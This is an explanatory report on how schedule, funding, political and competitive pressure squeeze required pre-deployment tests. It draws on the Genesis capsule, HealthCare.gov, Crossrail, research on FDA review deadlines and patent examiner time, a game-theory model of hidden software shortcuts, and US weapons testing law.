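# Keeping required pre-deployment tests under schedule and funding pressure

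## What a required test is and why it gets squeezed

A required test is one that a law, contract, technical standard or published company policy obliges an organisation to carry out before it deploys a product. Such tests apply to aircraft, weapons, medicines, government websites and some AI models. The programme (the organisation that builds the product and is responsible for its cost and schedule) often also controls the time and money for the test. The tester (the person or body that runs or judges the test) may work inside or outside the programme. When a programme falls behind schedule or runs short of money, its managers can usually take time or money from testing more easily than from anything else.

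### The basic terms

Before a company can sell a new household smoke alarm, a regulation might require it to put a sample in a chamber of smoke and show that the alarm sounds within a set time. This is a required test, and the set time is its pass mark. A test without a pass mark is of little use. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015), written for the US Congress, found that test documents for the federal health insurance website lacked criteria for deciding whether a system had passed.

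A release gate is a decision point that a product may not pass until it meets stated conditions. At the alarm company this might be a meeting where the head of product safety reads the smoke results and signs the order to ship, or refuses to. NASA's *General FAQs* describe "key decision points" at which a named authority judges whether a project is ready for its next phase. The gate is separate from the test, and a programme can keep one while losing the other. The test provides evidence, and the gate requires someone with the power to stop the product to look at it.

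A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. NASA uses the word only for permission given after a requirement has gone under formal change control, and calls earlier permission a "deviation". NASA's *Waiver Process* slides also define an "exception" as permanent relief from a requirement that cannot apply to the product at all. The alarm company could fairly ask for an exception from a mains-wiring test if its alarm runs only on batteries. Having to wait until spring for a slot in the smoke chamber would not justify an exception, because the slides rule out "too hard, expensive, or time consuming" as grounds.

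Substitution means replacing a required test with analysis, simulation or a smaller test. This can be legitimate. NASA accepts four methods of verifying that a product meets its requirements (test, analysis, inspection and demonstration), and the alarm company might reasonably reuse old battery results if the battery has not changed. Substitution becomes a problem when the replacement doesn't check what the original test was meant to check.

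The Genesis capsule, which brought particles of solar wind back to Earth in September 2004, is a clear case. Sensors were supposed to detect the capsule slowing in the atmosphere and trigger its parachutes, but the designers had drawn the sensors upside down. According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the project had planned to spin them in a centrifuge, which would have shown which way they faced. It dropped that test, and an electrical engineer compared the drawings with those of an earlier capsule, Stardust, instead. He lacked the background to read complex mechanical drawings and got the comparison wrong. Managers learned of the change only from a cryptic bullet point, shown at two reviews, that mentioned a move to a "unit test". They assumed this test would check the sensors' orientation, but it checked only that the circuit was continuous. The engineer never filed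 the change request that the project's rules required, and the board thought a request would probably have led someone to examine the sensors critically. The capsule hit the Utah desert with its parachutes unopened, although the board expected scientists to recover most of the science from the wreck.

An end-to-end test is a test of the whole assembled system, run as it will be used. For the alarm, that means screwing it to a ceiling, letting a cushion smoulder below, and checking whether the noise wakes someone behind a closed bedroom door. Testing the sensor, battery and horn separately cannot establish this, because the horn might draw so much current that the sensor cuts out.

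*Lost in Translation* (Young and Novack, 2017), by two analysts at a NASA contractor, lists nine space systems in which a part or a command was the wrong way round. Engineers caught three of the errors before flight, in tests after assembly or of the integrated system. The other six flew, and three of those flights ended with the loss of the vehicle. The list covers only known errors, so it cannot show how many missions skipped such a test and came to no harm. In Young and Novack's worked example, if builders make a fatal error once in 1,000 times and a whole-system test misses one such error in 100, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. They assumed that hundredfold reduction, and the real figure depends on how closely the test resembles use.

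### Who can change a requirement

| Source of the requirement | Example for the smoke alarm | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulation bars sale before the smoke test | The legislature, or a regulator using powers that the legislature gave it |
| Contract | A landlord buys 10,000 alarms on condition that a laboratory tests a sample first | Buyer and maker, by agreement |
| Technical standard | An industry committee publishes a test method and a pass mark | The committee, when it revises the standard |
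| Company policy | The maker publishes a promise to run every new model for 90 days before sale | The maker alone, whenever it likes |

A technical standard usually binds nobody until a law, contract or policy adopts it. Whoever owns a requirement usually decides whether others can depart from it. At NASA's Ames research centre, staff who want relief from an agency-wide requirement may need direction from its owner at headquarters, while a project can grant relief from requirements it set for itself. As the table shows, company policy is weak because the people who want to release the product may also own the rule that holds it back.

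Programmes also sometimes misjudge who set their deadline. HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the US health department's internal watchdog, found that some staff and contractors believed the law had fixed that date. The law instead required coverage to begin by 1 January 2014. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, never seriously discussed moving the launch.

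### Why testing absorbs the pressure

End-to-end testing comes last because it needs a complete system. As a contractor on HealthCare.gov told the inspectors, "You can't test what is not built." Every delay in earlier work therefore leaves less time for testing.

Its cost is also easy to see. The smoke chamber has a daily rate, the testers draw salaries, and each week of testing is a week without sales. The benefit is harder to see, because when an alarm works in a fire, nobody can identify the family that would have died without the test. The test looks like wasted money in hindsight if it finds nothing, and it delays the product further if it finds a fault.

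*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why companies fail to benefit from improvement methods that work well elsewhere. It attributes the failure to the economic, social and psychological setting in which managers introduce a method, and says the choice of method has little to do with it. *Superstitious Learning*, published by The Systems Thinker, says companies reward people who handle crises over people who prevent them. This research concerns quality programmes and product development, so applying it to required tests is an inference. Repenning has made a similar inference about safety in high-risk industries where feedback comes late, according to MIT Sloan's account of his 2025 book.

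### The schedule arithmetic

Suppose the alarm company plans a 24-month programme, with 18 months of building and 6 of testing. Building runs over by a modest 15%, or 2.7 months, but the launch date doesn't change. The testing window, meaning the time the tester has with the product before the release decision, shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, a 45% cut that nobody decided to make.

The share of testing time lost equals the percentage overrun in building multiplied by the ratio of building time to testing time. Here that is 0.15 × 18/6 = 0.45, or 45%. With three months of building for each month of testing, every 1% of overrun removes 3% of the testing time, and an overrun of one third removes all of it. If the company had moved the date instead, the same 2.7 months would have lengthened the whole programme by about 11%.

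Cutting the time for testing by 45%, from 6 months to 3.3, can reduce what the tests accomplish by more than 45%. If a full round of tests takes two months and repairing what it finds takes one, a company with six months can test, make repairs and test again, with a month to spare. With 3.3 months, it can test and repair only once, so it ships repairs that nobody has tested.

HealthCare.gov followed this pattern closely. CMS was still changing the site's requirements well into 2013, but the launch date did not change. *HealthCare.gov failures surface at Hill hearing* (Associated Press, 2013) reported that contractors told Congress they had tested their own components, but that the whole system was not tested until the last couple of weeks before launch. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS never completed full end-to-end testing because the pieces arrived too late. A limited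 performance test on 26 September showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and a contractor more than doubled the site's computing capacity within days. Outages still began within two hours of opening, and six people chose a plan on the first day.

The arithmetic explains why testing was squeezed in this case, but people then chose to accept it. By August the CMS technical team knew that testing would not finish, and they later told inspectors that launching on time had been the priority. The inspectors considered the absence of clear leadership, rather than the missing testing, the main cause of the failure.

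Crossrail, the railway under London, missed its opening date. Its sponsors had agreed in 2010 to open the central section in December 2018. *Completing Crossrail* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes how managers responded to delay in early 2018 by alternating periods of train and signalling tests with periods of construction. The software was also late, so the tests gave few meaningful results, and they used up spare time and space that the construction workers needed. In August 2018 the company announced that it would not open the section in December.

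### Four kinds of pressure

Schedule pressure comes from a fixed date, and moving the date relieves it. Crossrail is the plain example.

Funding pressure comes from a fixed or shrinking budget, and delays often make it worse because staff have to be paid for longer. Between March and December 2018, the forecast cost of Crossrail's contract for track and tunnel systems rose by £189 million, or 25%. Genesis had a capped budget and faced cancellation if it overspent. NASA approved it with an 11% reserve, which had fallen to 7.2% by the mission's critical design review. The board listed the cap among the root causes of the crash. Funding pressure also left the project thinly staffed. The contractor's chief systems engineer held three jobs, and his team did not review the procedures or results of lower-level tests.

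Political pressure comes from people outside the programme who stand to lose something if the launch date slips, and it can work without anyone giving an order. Some officials working on HealthCare.gov feared that a late launch would help members of Congress who wanted to repeal the health law. The main contractor, CGI Federal, did not ask for more time because it believed that CMS would refuse, given the White House's public commitment to 1 October.

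Competitive pressure comes from a rival's release date, which the company can't change. If another maker announces a cheaper smoke alarm for March, the company may lose customers with every week it spends testing its own alarm in the smoke chamber. AI developers who shorten a model's testing because a competitor is about to release one are responding to the same pressure.

A programme can face several of these pressures at once, so it helps to identify which one is squeezing the test. For example, a later date won't help a programme that has run out of money, nor will extra money help a team whose minister has already announced the opening.

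### Five ways to weaken a requirement

If there is too little time to run the required test, and the deployment date and budget stay fixed, the requirement is relaxed in one of five ways.

- The programme deletes the test. NASA considered this for the Green Run, a ground firing of its Moon rocket's core stage, before deciding to keep it.
- It substitutes something easier, as the Genesis project did when it exchanged a centrifuge for a set of drawings.
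- It narrows the scope or lowers the pass mark. The alarm company might test with the bedroom door open, or allow the alarm 90 seconds to sound where the original limit was 60.
- It defers the test until after deployment. Four days before HealthCare.gov opened, the head of CMS signed an interim authorisation that let the main system run for six months while security testing continued.
- It leaves the requirement on paper and starves the tester of time, staff or access. Genesis had a "Red Team" of reviewers to examine its design and testing, and for the June 2000 review they got three days, to avoid disturbing the project's schedule.

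A programme can defer a test in good faith. CMS carried out more security tests that December and signed a full authorisation in March 2014, within the six months. Until then, though, the site's users carried the risk, and a programme has less reason to hurry its tests once its product is on sale.

Of the five ways to squeeze a test, giving the tester too few resources is the hardest to challenge, because it needs no waiver. Anyone who checked the Genesis file would have found that the review had taken place. Cuts to the Pentagon test office, which independently judges whether US weapons work, raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the legal duty to test remains but fewer people are left to carry it out.

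## What deadlines do to the quality of testing and review

A shorter testing window ought to let more faults through. To show this, researchers need records of how long testers had and what later went wrong. Much of the data comes from offices that approve drugs and patents, because they have such records for thousands of decisions.

### US drug review after 1992

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review the evidence that the drug is safe and works. For two decades before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for these reviews, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews. It had six months for a "priority" drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory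 alternative or greatly improves on existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard one, reduced to 10 after 1997. The FDA had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. A review that had already missed its deadline could no longer count towards this target, so the FDA had much less reason to hurry it.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied how this clock changed the timing of decisions on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely a drug was to be approved if it had not been approved already. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals of standard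 drugs peaked in the twelfth month while the limit was 12 months. When the limit became 10 months, the approval rate in the tenth month jumped. Reviews that began before the 1992 law had no such peaks. Because the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

### Were the drugs approved near the deadline less safe?

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had more safety problems. The FDA objected at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it could not replicate the study's numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, called the gap between the two sets of data "considerable". Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, continued the dispute in the same journal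 that year.

Throckmorton also pointed out that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group is small and unusual. The FDA approved some of those drugs early, perhaps because their evidence was clear, and others late, perhaps after asking the company for more work. Any difference in safety might then come from the drugs themselves rather than from haste.

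In a 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with data from a longer period, covering 337 drugs that companies submitted under the deadlines between 1993 and 2006. They compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before it with drugs approved at any other time. They adjusted for the year, the disease, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, priority status and the company's previous approvals.

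| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, near-deadline drugs against others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The label gained a new "black-box" warning of a serious side effect | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| The maker dropped one or more dosage forms | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The intervals here, calculated from the study's standard errors, show the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and they are very wide. An odds ratio compares odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), so 6.92 does not mean that withdrawal was 6.92 times as likely. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would imply withdrawals of about 12% among near-deadline drugs, with an interval of 3% to 39%. The estimate for dosage forms is compatible with no effect. Near-deadline drugs also had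 about 70% more safety alerts, in a smaller sample of 247.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm from rushing occurred at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved close to the deadline may have skipped the committee more often than others, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If they are right, the FDA may have approved the same drugs it would have approved without deadlines, but with worse instructions for using them.

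In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 study, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the study left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could produce the same pattern) and that its data contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

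Both sides had a position to defend, since Lanthier and Nardinelli had already argued the FDA's case in 2008 and Carpenter had published his result twice. The evidence that approvals bunch before the deadline looks secure, because the FDA's own deputy director described the pattern. The harm to patients is unproven. Safety withdrawals are so rare that correcting a few records can change the estimate a lot. For the same reason, the lack of a significant result in a sample of this size is weak evidence that deadlines do no harm.

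Better data alone would not settle the matter, because nobody assigns drugs to approval dates at random. A difficult application takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and the drug may also be more likely to have a hidden problem. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues matched near-deadline drugs to similar ones approved at other times, but they could match only on what they had recorded. They also studied only approved drugs. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can refuse approval for now and return the application to the company, and the study can't show how often a deadline led to that cautious outcome.

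Later research has mostly examined fast review in general, not reviews that run into their deadlines. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, an analysis of US drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018, found more safety events among drugs that had received priority review. When the researchers considered all the approval factors together, they reported long-term use and a boxed warning already on the label at approval as the independent predictors. Those are features of the drug and are little evidence of how hurried its reviewers were. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think-tank briefing, uses newer research to argue that a regulator can bring drugs to market sooner without giving up safety. That could be true even if deadlines do harm, because a regulator that removes wasted steps from a review may have as much time as before to check the label.

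### Approvals in December

If rushing causes harm, it should also cause harm when no law sets the deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined this using drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten or eleven days of each month and just before national holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

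Official review deadlines can't easily explain this pattern, because they run from the date a company applies and their length differs between countries. The FDA's financial year doesn't explain it either, because it ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators try to finish pending work before a natural break. Rejecting a drug would be just as quick as approving it, but they suggest that hurried regulators approve more drugs because approvals are visible output, rejections draw protests from companies and patients, and any harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

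In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months of the same year. The US estimate is less certain than the European one because it is significant only at the 10% level with the full set of controls. Each nine-percentage-point rise in December's share of the year's approvals was associated with about 10% more reports of adverse effects per December drug in the United States, and the European figure was similar.

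The number of reports depends heavily on how many people take a drug, so a popular drug can collect more than a dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues therefore controlled for market size in the US data, and the December increase remained. They also checked whether regulators left the most novel drugs until the end of the year, and found that drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets.

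Another check, which is harder to interpret, tested whether companies time their applications so that weak drugs come up for decision in a busy December. The researchers used US application dates to identify drugs due for a decision in December, whether or not the decision came then. These drugs had no more adverse reports than others, which counts against such timing. It also casts some doubt on whether rushing causes the harm, because if December decisions make drugs less safe, drugs due that month should do somewhat worse. That difference might not appear if the due date is a poor guide to the actual decision date, or if the sample is too small to show a modest effect.

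Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the harm. The United States and the European Union together approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month collects about 1,200 adverse reports. An extra 20% for the December drugs comes to roughly 18,500 reports a year. In the US data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. These numbers are uncertain because a report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm and doesn't establish that it did. The researchers also could not measure the benefit to patients who received a useful drug sooner, so they left open whether the rush did more harm than good. They argued, however, that a regulator wanting looser standards would have no reason to loosen them only at the end of the year.

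### Patent examiners with less time

The drug studies compare decisions made on different dates and infer that some received less care. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets in advance how many hours examiners get for each application. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average. Each promotion cuts their allotted time by 10% to 15%, so examiners in the top pay grade get about half as long as those in the lowest.

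Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reported that the data covered 1.4 million applications, and that examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

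Patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time because, under patent law, the office presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who wants to refuse it must find a reason and write it down. If time runs out before the examiner finds one, the applicant gets the patent. An office that presumed applications invalid might wrongly refuse more of them when its examiners were short of time.

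Another possible explanation is that examiners grow more lenient with experience. Written Description (2014), a patent-law blog, noted earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who found that more experienced examiners grant more patents and that this did not seem to be due only to who stays in the job. Following the same examiner through several promotions helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of having fewer hours, because hours fall in steps while experience builds gradually. It can't separate the effect of fewer hours from the other changes that come with promotion, such as pay and standing.

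Frakes and Wasserman also had no list of patents that courts had found invalid. They assumed that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average, so they treated the extra grants as errors. Their study is still stronger evidence than the drug studies that less time changes decisions, because its sample is far larger and they knew how many hours examiners at each grade received. The drug studies come closer to measuring actual harm.

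### Why a developer hides a shortcut

People who build a product under a deadline can also save time in ways that nobody else sees. Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, used game theory to work out when a software developer would take such shortcuts. He used "shortcut" to mean a flaw that a developer knowingly leaves in the product to stay on schedule. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release on the work, described a shortcut that shut down a plant.

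The model has two developers, here called Ana and Ben, who report to the same manager. Each has a deadline that is unrealistic with probability *p*, and neither knows whether the other's is. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work and has nothing to decide. One with an unrealistic deadline can either ask for more time or take a shortcut, which the manager will not be able to trace. There are three possible costs:

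- *C* is the damage to a developer's career from reporting a delay while the other appears to be on time.
- *Q*₁ is the cost to each of them if one takes a shortcut, because poor software harms the whole company's name.
- *Q*₂ is the cost to each of them if both do.

In the model, *C* is greater than *Q*₂, which is greater than *Q*₁. Suppose Ana's deadline is unrealistic and she expects Ben to be honest about his. If his is unrealistic too, both will ask for more time and neither will look bad. Asking therefore hurts her only if Ben's deadline is realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*, so her expected loss from asking is (1 − *p*)*C*. Her loss from taking a shortcut is *Q*₁. Honesty is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*C* is no more than *Q*₁, that is, when *p* is at least 1 − *Q*₁/*C*.

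With *C* = 4 and *Q*₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, Ana's expected loss from asking for more time is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so she takes the shortcut, where her loss is 2. If 60% are unrealistic, her expected loss from asking is 1.6, so she asks for more time.

Below the threshold, developers take a shortcut every time they meet an unrealistic deadline, so more of these deadlines mean more shortcuts. At the threshold, shortcuts fall to zero because so many people are late that being late no longer makes anyone stand out. Managers usually try to protect quality by adding slack to the schedule. In this example, adding enough slack to reduce unrealistic deadlines from 60% to 40% would raise the share of tasks with shortcuts from zero to 40%. Eliminating unrealistic deadlines would also prevent shortcuts, but only reducing them can lead to more shortcuts.

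The result also depends on what Ana believes about Ben. If she expects him to hide his delays, taking a shortcut is always better for her, no matter how common unrealistic deadlines are. So above the threshold, the model has two possible outcomes, one in which everyone on the team is honest and one in which everyone cheats. Austin assumed that the developers would settle on honesty because it leaves both of them better off.

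Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, ran what they describe as the first experimental test of the model. One of their two experiments used real programming tasks. In the other, 48 students at a German university played the game for money, with unrealistic deadlines 40%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another. The researchers set the costs so that, under the model, honesty should take over when 50% of deadlines were unrealistic. Students took fewer shortcuts when nearly all deadlines were unrealistic, but the change came at a higher percentage than the model predicts. In an earlier trial with different costs and a threshold of two thirds, players had failed to settle on honesty even at 90%. People who dislike risk may hold back from honesty for longer, because an honest player does badly if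 their partner turns out to be on time.

The press release's advice to "turn up the schedule pressure" is therefore a poor guide for managers. In the model, a developer who asks for more time gets it, but HealthCare.gov's main contractor did not ask because it expected the agency to refuse. The formula also suggests a safer remedy: reducing what a developer loses by reporting a delay. If *C* falls from 4 to 3.2, the threshold falls from 50% to 37.5% without the manager setting any impossible deadlines.

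### From reviews to tests

FDA reviewers and patent examiners judge evidence but don't run the tests that produce it. By the time a drug company applies for approval, its trials in humans have usually taken five to ten years, and the application can exceed 100,000 pages. The FDA's review period starts only then, so the drug studies are about hurried approval decisions made after the test results are available. If a programme cuts the test itself, some of those results never exist, and a reviewer can't recover them even with more time. The damage could be greater than anything the drug studies found, but those studies provide no way to estimate it.

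A test with a fixed procedure and a clear pass mark, such as a smoke alarm sounding within 60 seconds, has an advantage over a review because it leaves a tired tester little room to be generous. A deadline is more likely to lead people to shorten, replace or remove such a test than to grade it leniently.

The patent study is most relevant to open-ended tests, in which testers search for faults and the product passes if they find none. Like a patent examiner, a tester has to find a reason to reject, so less time to look means more passes. If a tester has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular fault, she will miss it 12% of the time in a 20-day test. Cutting the test by 45%, to 11 days, raises that to 31%.

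DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a newsletter summary of a research review, reports that studies described effects of time pressure most often in quality assurance. The reviewers thought this might be partly because testing traditionally comes last. A count of reports can't show how large the effects are, but it is consistent with HealthCare.gov and Crossrail, where delays in earlier work left less time for testing.

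In Austin's model, developers can hide their shortcuts because the manager cannot trace them. A required test can reveal some of the resulting faults before release. When a late programme shortens the test, testers may have more hidden faults to find in less time.

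## Writing a test requirement that binds

When a programme runs late, its managers look for the cheapest reading of the test requirement. The wording determines which cuts they can make themselves and which need someone else's permission. A rule for the smoke alarm could be loose or tight on each of these points:

| Drafting choice | Loose wording | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|
| What to test, and in what state | "The alarm" | An alarm from the production line, fixed to a ceiling, with the battery that customers get |
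| Pass mark | "Performs satisfactorily" | Sounds within 60 seconds |
| What has to wait | "Testing should precede launch" | No alarm leaves the warehouse until the head of product safety has the laboratory's report |
| Who may waive the test | Nobody named, so the project manager decides | The chief executive, in writing, before design work starts |
| Who must hear of it | Nobody | The board, within a week |
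| When the criteria are fixed | After the first results | Before the first test |

US weapons law addresses almost all of these points, and Congress has amended it for four decades.

### Why Congress wrote weapons tests into law

Until late 1983, one Pentagon director oversaw both developmental tests, which check a weapon against its specification, and operational tests, which check whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic combat conditions. The Department of Defense noted at the time that each service also had a test agency separate from the commands that developed its weapons. This arrangement had not produced good evidence. GAO testified in June 1983 (*Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*) that the Pentagon had too few aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare, so it was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. GAO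 was also concerned that pressure from programmes kept decision-makers from giving test results enough weight.

At a hearing on the same day, Senator William Roth said that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible, as did Pentagon officers and civilians, whose reputations depended on it. He saw benefits in speed as long as someone independent checked what the weapon could do. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reprints his statement.

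*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, traces the law that created the Pentagon's test office to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. POGO's *Independent weapons testing comes under fire again* recounts that the defence industry fought the proposal. The Senate still backed it 91 to 5, and the office opened in November 1983.

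The live-fire law of 1986 followed a dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. Colonel James Burton, who pressed for realistic tests, ordered one in which testers would fire Soviet weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition. The night before, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water so that the vehicle would not explode. Congress then required tests on vehicles "configured for combat", and defined the phrase as carrying all the dangerous materials normally on board, including flammables and explosives, which rules out replacing ammunition with water.

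### Which decision waits for which report

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* governs operational tests of major weapons programmes. It places a release gate between low-rate initial production and full production. Low-rate production is a limited early run that supplies weapons for testing, sets up the production base and lets output rise gradually. The law sets out this sequence:

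1. The director of the Pentagon test office approves the test plan in writing, including its projected funding. Testing may not start without that approval.
2. The director decides how many weapons the Pentagon must buy for the test.
3. Typical military users operate the weapon in realistic combat conditions. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in work that the Pentagon plans for them to do in combat. Modelling, simulation and reviews of documents do not satisfy the requirement on their own.
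4. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
5. The secretary of defence, two under secretaries and the defence committees in Congress receive the report. Congress must get exactly the same text as the secretary, who may attach comments.
6. Only then may the Pentagon make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production.

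Several of these steps block a particular way of weakening a test. Funding is approved before the test, so a programme cannot present a thorough plan without the money to carry it out. The rule about identical text stops officials from softening the report before it reaches Congress. The limit on simulation lets a programme simulate part of the test but not all of it.

Section 4171 contains no waiver for the operational test itself. A programme can still depart from its detailed test plan, but *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the section of the U.S. Code that created the director's office, requires the director's annual report to assess such waivers and deviations.

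The law requires the director to report before full production, but the report need not be favourable, so the secretary can approve a weapon that the director has judged unsuitable. Congress would find it hard to set one pass mark for both rifles and submarines. It left the judgement to the director and made sure that its own committees, which influence the weapon's budget, would see the report.

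The gate blocks full production but not use. If the Pentagon sends a weapon into operation earlier, the director's report is due only "as soon as practicable" after that decision, so troops can depend on the weapon before anyone has finished evaluating it. The law also makes each programme pay for its own test, which gives a programme that has overspent a reason to want a cheaper test.

### Live-fire tests and the early waiver

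Section 4172 of the U.S. Code covers major vehicles and weapons with features that protect their users, as well as missiles and large munitions programmes. Testers must fire at a combat-configured vehicle with the munitions an enemy would probably use, and they must focus on likely casualties among its users. They test missiles and munitions by firing them at realistic targets. The rule also applies to upgrades likely to significantly change a system's survivability or a munition's lethality, so a programme can't rely indefinitely on a test of the first version.

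Congress tightened this requirement in stages. The 1986 law barred full production until after the test. A 1987 amendment required a report to Congress, and a 1989 amendment barred full production of new systems until after that report as well. The secretary of defence signs the report, while the director of the test office monitors the testing.

Unlike the operational test, the live-fire test can be waived. To waive it, the secretary must certify to Congress that the test would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical" and explain how the Pentagon will judge the weapon instead. For a protected vehicle or weapon, the secretary can approve a substitute in which testers fire at components and analysts supplement the results with modelling and combat data. The president can suspend the whole section of the law in time of war or mobilisation.

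The timing of the waiver matters most. The secretary normally has to certify before the programme enters system development. If a vehicle enters development in 2027 and is two years late by 2031, its managers can't get a waiver to recover the time, because the deadline passed in 2027. A waiver requested in 2027 is more likely to reflect a real difficulty with the test, since there is no delay yet to recover. Congress loosened this rule in 2002 for programmes that skip the early stages, and the secretary may now certify as soon as practicable after those programmes start.

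A required test can still come too late to be useful. A National Academies committee examined the plan for the Army's Comanche helicopter. The live-fire tests would finish just before full production, as the law required, but by then the Army would have contracted for 72 aircraft, about 15% of the planned purchase. The committee warned that the Army might be unable to retrofit those aircraft if the tests revealed a design fault. Section 4172 requires programmes to test early enough to correct the design before full production, but "sufficiently early" is harder to enforce than a date or a maximum number of aircraft.

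### Programmes outside the definition

The operational-test rule applies only to a "major defense acquisition program". The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* sets the threshold at more than $1 billion for research and testing or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. Until December 2025 the figures were $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, so inflation accounts for part of the increase. The secretary of defence can adjust the amounts.

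The definition excludes some programmes regardless of cost, including software programmes and those on two faster routes, which are together called the middle tier of acquisition. Rapid prototyping aims to field a working prototype within five years. Rapid fielding uses proven technology and aims to start production within six months. Under section 3602, both routes need a process for demonstrating and evaluating performance, but no production decision has to wait for a report from the Pentagon test office. Congress intended these routes for programmes lasting two to five years, but once a service has fielded something, it may repeat the five-year period without limit.

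The director can bring an exempt programme back under the office's oversight by designating it as major. Coverage therefore depends on the discretion of an office that lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites GAO's finding that 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. It also quotes GAO on concerns that the services were "potentially using" these faster routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not establish how many programmes chose a faster route for that reason.

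GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether the law should explicitly require some form of oversight for middle-tier programmes, but GAO made no formal recommendation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The gap exists because coverage depends partly on how the Pentagon buys a weapon, even though a faulty vehicle is just as dangerous to soldiers whichever route it took. A rule for smoke alarms would have the same gap if it covered only alarms developed under a company's "standard product process", because managers could avoid the smoke-chamber test by calling the next model a pilot.

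### The two-month standard for COVID-19 vaccines

In guidance issued on 6 October 2020, the FDA asked companies seeking emergency use of a COVID-19 vaccine for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that they had watched at least half of the trial's participants for that long. The FDA reasoned that serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Two months would also give some indication of whether protection faded quickly.

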